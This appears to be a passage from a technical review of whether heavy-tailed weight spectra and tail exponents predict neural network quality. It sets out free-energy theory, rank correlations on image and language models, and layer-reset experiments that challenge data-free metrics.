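With weight decay that grows roughly as √n/d, the interpolation peak disappears and the error follows (n/d)^(−1+1/(2γ)) up to n of order d^(2γ+1). Beyond that, even the weakest feature exceeds the noise, and the error falls as d²/n. According to Defilippis and colleagues, the Bayes-optimal estimate has the same rates in both ranges, so a well-tuned student's error is within a constant factor of the optimum. Weak weight decay also achieves the optimal rate when samples are so few that learned noise is negligible, or so many that every feature exceeds the noise.

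### Tail exponents as predictors of quality

In practice, nobody knows the target of an image classifier or a language model. Martin, Peng and Mahoney, in their study comparing GPT with GPT2-small, proposed judging such models by their weights alone. They fitted a power law x^(−a) to the large eigenvalues of WᵀW in each layer. They then averaged the exponent a, several norms, and combinations of the two, such as a times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, over the layers. Within a series of related image models, some of these averages closely tracked published accuracy. According to their theory, well-trained layers have exponents between 2 and 6, while lower values indicate overfitting and higher ones undertraining.

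*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) states the hypothesis that the tail exponent is negatively correlated with performance, but qualifies it with "if true". Other researchers have since used the exponent to choose how much of each layer to prune and to set each layer's learning rate and weight decay.

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to give the approach a statistical basis. They treat a network's last layer as a linear regression on the features that earlier layers compute. The quality of these features is measured by the Bayes free energy, which is low when the features make the training labels probable under random last-layer weights. Calculating it normally requires the data. But if the last-layer weights are the smallest ones that fit the labels exactly, the data-dependent part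 can be written in terms of the weights. Up to constants that are equal for models trained on the same dataset, the free energy is the average of

½(hx − ln x)

over the squared singular values x of the last layer, where h is the precision (inverse variance) assumed for the random weights.

With the best choice of h, the free energy is half the logarithm of the ratio between the arithmetic and geometric means of x, plus a constant. It is lowest when all singular values are equal, which makes the spectrum flat, although the formula was meant to explain the success of heavy tails. To connect it with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues assume that the spectrum follows the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur law, in which κ sets the strength of repulsion between eigenvalues. They prove that each κ has a best scale and that the free energy at that scale falls as κ rises.

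At the best scale, a larger κ narrows the spectrum because the law's exponential cutoff tightens as κ rises. Their formulas for the moments then give a fixed mean and a variance proportional to 1 + 2/κ. They describe a larger κ as making the tail heavier, which is correct if the cutoff stays fixed. The optimum is κ = ∞, the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur law. Wilson and colleagues point this out and argue that trained weights mostly cannot reach it, because random weights do not fit complex data. On this account, a trained network has a heavy tail because it had to fit the data, and better networks stay closer to random weights.

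### How well the predictors work

The same paper compares the free energy with the older measures on image classifiers. The table gives rank correlations between each measure and ImageNet accuracy, which should be negative for all three if they work as intended. One of the groups is defined by dropout, a training method that randomly switches off features.

| Models | Tail exponent | Largest eigenvalue | Free energy |
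|---|---|---|---|
| Older ResNet, DenseNet and VGG models | +0.54 | −0.89 | +0.48 |
| Current models without dropout | +0.58 | +0.35 | −0.71 |
| Models with dropout before the last layer | −0.08 | −0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | +0.77 | −0.31 | +0.14 |

The tail exponent's correlation with accuracy has the wrong sign in three of the four groups of models. In the first group, which contains the model families from the original study, the size of the weights predicts accuracy well but the shape of the tail does not. On the current models, size does not predict accuracy well either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that developers have tuned these models so heavily that their weights are over-regularised.

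The free energy does best on the current models without dropout and has almost no predictive value for the last two groups. For language models, its correlations are −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. Neither is significant at the usual 5% level, which for six models requires a rank correlation of about 0.89 in magnitude.

During the training of image models, the free energy follows the test loss with correlations above 0.92, but only if h comes from the epoch with the lowest test loss. Finding that epoch requires the test data that the method is supposed to do without. When h is recalculated from the weights at every epoch, the correlation is very poor. Both choices work for the Pythia models, but their test loss mostly falls during training, so any quantity that rises or falls steadily would also correlate with it.

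Wilson and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, so the labels had no relation to the images. The high-temperature law still fitted the spectrum very well. A good fit to this family of curves therefore isn't evidence that a network has learned useful features.

### Changing the spectrum without changing the function

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, question the whole approach. They argue that a measure of what a network does should stay nearly the same when the weights change without changing the network's function.

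Rescaling the weights can change size-based measures without changing test error. In a two-layer network with ReLU activations, multiplying the first layer by a positive number b and dividing the second by b leaves the output unchanged. This multiplies the eigenvalues of the first layer by b² and divides those of the second by b², so norms can take almost any value. The tail exponent stays the same because rescaling does not change the shape of a spectrum.

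Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the exponent by training 100 small networks to classify handwritten digits. The networks had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and all layers had average exponents between 3.8 and 4.8. They then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. Resetting any of the three middle layers lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, but many exponents moved far outside the supposedly good range of 2 to 6. Replacing a layer with new random weights instead reduced accuracy to chance, but the exponents were distributed much as they were after a reset. The exponent therefore could not be used to distinguish a harmless change from a destructive one. About 17% of untrained 512-by-512 layers also have an exponent in the 2 to 6 range.

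Results were similar for larger models. In the language model Pythia-1B, resetting the query, key and value weights of one block lowered next-token accuracy from 47.7% to 42.2% on average, while the mean exponent of these layers was 29. For ResNet34, a vision transformer and two GPT-2 models, the correlations between a randomised layer's exponent and performance were between −0.13 and 0.01.

These experiments show that a good exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful layer. They are weaker evidence against a correlation among normally trained networks, because normal training does not produce a network with one reset layer. The function also changes somewhat, as Pythia's loss of 5.5 points shows.

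To address the first objection, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the singular values of every layer throughout training, with exponents between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20, and trained only the singular vectors. Fixing the spectrum lowered accuracy by several points compared with ordinary training, but the choice of exponent made no meaningful difference, with all three groups reaching nearly the same accuracy, about 90%. When the singular values were free to change, networks that started with exponents between 1 and 3 failed to generalise, so an extremely uneven starting spectrum can prevent learning. The exponents after training also correlated with those at the start, which suggests that standard initialisation partly explains why good models tend to have exponents in the same range.

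*Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a penalty pushing the spectrum towards a heavier tail gave better generalisation than conventional regularisation. Such a penalty also changes the size of the weights and the course of training, so the improvement may not come from the heavier tail.

### What a heavy tail means when the target is known

In the solvable models, a heavy tail can accompany a low error because a student that has recovered enough of a power-law target has the same tail as the target. The target's eigenvalue density is x^(−a), with a = 1 + 1/γ. Defilippis and colleagues note that under the best weight decay, the spectrum changes from isolated outliers to a heavy tail as the error falls, and they take this as support for Martin, Peng and Mahoney.

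The support is limited to targets that have a heavy tail. If all features are equally strong, a perfect student has no tail at all, and a tail in its spectrum would be a sign of error. For power-law targets, substituting a into the rate for the best weight decay shows that the error falls as

(n/d)^(−(3−a)/2), for a between 1 and 3.

A heavier tail (smaller a) therefore goes with faster learning. The error falls as (n/d)^(−0.75) with a = 1.5 but only as (n/d)^(−0.25) with a = 2.5, because a target with a heavier tail has more of its strength in a few easily learned features. This comparison is between tasks; within a single task, the target fixes a, which stays the same while more data reduce the error by orders of magnitude. Martin, Peng and Mahoney, however, compared models trained on the same task, where nothing in the solvable model would make the true exponent vary with quality. A fitted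 exponent could still vary, because the spectrum of a student trained on little data contains only part of the tail.

Hodgkinson and colleagues raise a related objection to any explanation that derives heavy tails from the data alone. If such an explanation were complete, different architectures trained on the same dataset should have similar exponents, but measurements show that they do not. The objection is weaker if a layer's target depends on the rest of the network, because the weight matrices of two architectures may then be fitting different targets even when the images and labels are identical.

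### When the target is unknown

Without knowing the target, we cannot infer the strength of the hidden features from the spectrum. In the quadratic network with scarce data, these features affect the student almost exactly as label noise does, because δ depends only on the sum E + Δ/2. A spectrum that implies a sum of 0.5 is consistent with label noise of variance 0.9 and a student error of 0.05, or with noise of variance 0.1 and an error of 0.45. Only information about the labels or a test on new data can distinguish these cases.

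Removal experiments use data, so they give information that the spectrum alone does not. The solvable model predicts that deleting the noise bulk after training should improve performance on new data. In the example with α = 0.1, deleting it would lower the error from 0.30 to 0.05 but worsen the fit to the training labels. The experiments on language models described earlier found no such improvement.

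The spectral bulk in these models is therefore not just learned noise that can be discarded. Part of it may be initial weights to which other layers have adapted, as in the image classifier that relied on its frozen random layers. If so, the bulk's second moment does not measure overfitting, and the three-part formula cannot convert a measured spectrum into a test error. A more direct check would be to remove the same singular values and measure both training and test loss, because only removing learned noise should move the two losses in opposite directions.
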